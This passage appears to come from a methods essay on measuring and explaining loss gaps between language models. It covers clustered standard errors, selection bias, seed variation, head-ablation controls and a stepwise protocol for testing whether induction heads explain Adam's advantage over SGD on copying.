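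*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses another kind of cancellation, in which two parts push the output in opposite directions, so removing both may change nothing even though each one matters. Its method therefore also weakens supposedly unimportant parts by random amounts and searches for the combination that does the most damage. An explanation that passes this test is much more convincing than one tested only by a single joint removal.

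Causal scrubbing remains a demanding standard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it as one of two popular ways to validate causal claims, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even circuits from models trained to be easy to interpret are not fully faithful by this standard. The 2025 paper validates its circuits with averages instead.

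### The standard error of a paired gap

Before explaining a gap, researchers need to know that it is real. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the differences between two models on the same items, not their separate averages. For $n$ independent tokens with a mean gap of $\bar\Delta$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_\Delta^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B,$$

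where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two models' losses and $r$ is their correlation. If both deviations are 3 nats and the correlation is 0.98, the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6 nats. Treating the two sets of losses as unrelated would give 4.2 and make the standard error seven times too large.

Tokens from one document are not independent, though. If model B has learned to copy "Dursley", it will gain on the name every time it recurs, and a document in an unfamiliar language may favour the same model on every line. The standard error should therefore treat each document $c$ as a cluster:

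$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)\Big)^2}.$$

A clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each document before squaring them, so it grows when those deviations point the same way. On one reading benchmark, where several questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering made the standard error about three times as large.

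Even weak correlations between the gaps in one document matter when documents are long. For example, a sample might have 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, gaps with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and a correlation of 0.01 between gaps in the same document. The naive standard error is 0.0032 nats, but the clustered one is about $\sqrt{1+999\times0.01}=3.3$ times as large, or 0.0105. A mean gap of 0.02 nats is then 1.9 standard errors from zero instead of 6.3. Olsson and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one token from each of 10,000 texts. A slice's share of the gap is a ratio, so one can estimate its standard error by resampling whole documents and recalculating the share each time.

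### Why the largest gaps shrink

These formulas also assume that researchers chose the slice before seeing the gaps. Suppose that the lasting gaps on individual tokens, those that would remain after averaging over many training runs, are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, and that a single pair of runs adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The measured gaps then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.5^2}=0.54$ nats, and the largest 1% average 1.44 nats. Lasting differences account for only $0.2^2/0.54^2$, or 14%, of the variance, so the lasting gap on these tokens averages about 0.20 nats, and selecting them by their measured gaps exaggerates it sevenfold.

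Training a second pair of models and measuring the same tokens corrects this. The second pair's random variation did not influence which tokens were selected, so the average should fall to about 0.20.

A second pair of models does not correct for chance outcomes in the text. If a passage reports a coin landing heads, every model that favours heads will gain on that token, whatever its seed. Researchers need new documents to correct for this. They can use the largest gaps to suggest a rule, such as "surnames after a title", and then measure every token that fits the rule in text they haven't examined. New documents are even more important when the slice came from searching through hundreds of rules.

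*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) corrects for selection differently, by exchanging labels within pairs, as if the labels made no difference, and repeating the whole selection procedure. For token gaps, one could subtract the overall mean gap, flip the signs of all gaps in randomly chosen documents, and search for the best slice again. Repeating this many times would show how large the best slice's gap typically is by chance.

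### Two runs that differ only in seed

Evaluating two models on more text measures the gap between them more precisely, but it can't show whether their architectures caused the gap. Two runs of the same architecture also differ, because a random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Comparing such runs shows how large the loss gap on a slice of tokens can be without any intended difference between the models.

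van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released suitable models, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers whose training loss had spiked. A baseline built from one pair of runs could easily include such an outlier.

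Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs of each model size by measuring the KL divergence between their predictions on 4,662 tokens. The runs converged while learning word frequencies, then diverged sharply between steps 256 and about 2,000, as they began to use context. They then slowly converged again, though the smallest models hardly did. The turning point coincided with a rise in the in-context learning score, so several seeds are especially important when comparing checkpoints from around the time induction heads form.

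Seeds disagreed most on infrequent tokens and content words. On infrequent tokens the final models were even further apart than before training. These are also the tokens on which researchers have reported large gaps between optimizers and between architectures. The disagreement doesn't refute those findings, since two runs can make different predictions without either being better on average. It does mean that gaps on these slices are noisier and need more runs. (The five seeds include seed 3, so the results for the largest size may overstate normal variation.)

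*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between 410-million-parameter runs, excluding the two outliers. Between Pythia models of different sizes, the divergence ranged from 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.28 nats per token, which is large compared with the 0.03-nat gap between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. But divergence is not a difference in loss, and two runs that far apart may have the same mean loss.

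Whether a change in training appears to help or hurt copying can depend on the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether a language model benefits from first training on artificial bracket sequences. This training lowered the loss on verbatim retrieval by an average of 0.033 over three seeds, but raised it by 0.014 in one of them.

Other token-level patterns are very stable across runs. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) compares five runs and finds that a token's learning curve in one run is typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Token-level gaps can therefore be informative despite seed variation, but that variation has to be measured for the slice in question.

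### Controls for an ablation

An intervention also needs a baseline. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports that one natural way to switch off a head in GPT-2 small doesn't work, because it zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has already mixed its heads together. On a copying task, the effects of this procedure were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

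With the correct method, Huang chose five heads on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing these heads one at a time raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. But removing them also hurt arithmetic. The extra harm to copying was 0.139 nats, which was not clearly more than for random heads, and it fell to 0.056 in a larger rerun. The heads clearly mattered for copying, but the evidence that they were specific to it did not hold up.

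### A protocol for one claim

SGD's poor performance on rare tokens with large batches could come partly from weaker induction heads. If so, part of Adam's advantage comes from better copying, which is the claim to test.

1. Define the slices. Right copies are common tokens that complete a rare pair from earlier in the document. Wrong copies are common tokens after a word that something else followed last time. Control tokens are equally common and equally difficult, as judged by a third model, but follow a word new to the document. The claim predicts that Adam's advantage is larger on right copies than on controls, and smaller on wrong copies. Equal advantages on all three would count against it.

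2. Check the slices on a known case. An Adam checkpoint from after induction heads form should show this pattern when compared with one from before. If it doesn't, the slices can't test the claim. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such positive controls, along with a comparison of a model with itself and limits fixed in advance for what counts as no difference. Here the limit might be 0.05 nats.

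3. Measure the gap on new documents, with clustered standard errors. The extra advantage is Adam's mean advantage on right copies minus its mean advantage on controls. If its 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 0.05 nats, the claim fails. If the interval includes 0.05, the test needs more documents.

4. Train five models with each optimizer, using the same five seeds for both. Suppose the extra advantages are 0.31, 0.22, 0.40, 0.18 and 0.29 nats. Their mean is 0.28 and its standard error is 0.04, which gives an interval from 0.17 to 0.39. Comparing Adam runs with each other shows what seeds alone produce. The claim is in trouble if those differences are just as large, or if the sign of the extra advantage varies between seeds.

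5. Look for the mechanism. Score every head on repeated random tokens, at checkpoints with the same mean loss. If the SGD models have equally strong induction heads at that point, weaker heads are unlikely to explain the gap.

6. Intervene in both models by giving the induction heads activations from another text. Suppose this raises the loss on right copies, beyond any rise on controls, by 0.40 nats with Adam and 0.15 with SGD. The difference of 0.25 would account for most of the 0.28. It would count against the claim if other heads from the same layers had the same effect, or if the loss on wrong copies failed to fall. A small effect is harder to interpret, because other heads may take over the copying.

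7. Scrub the Adam model according to the detailed hypothesis, and report the recovery separately for right and wrong copies. Low recovery on right copies would mean that the heads help in some way other than the proposed one. Low recovery on wrong copies alone would mean that the hypothesis leaves out part of what determines when the model copies.

8. Make the mechanism easier to learn, much as Arora and colleagues added attention to convolutional models. Smeared keys would do this for both optimizers. If the SGD models then form equally strong induction heads but remain just as far behind on right copies, something other than induction heads is causing the gap.
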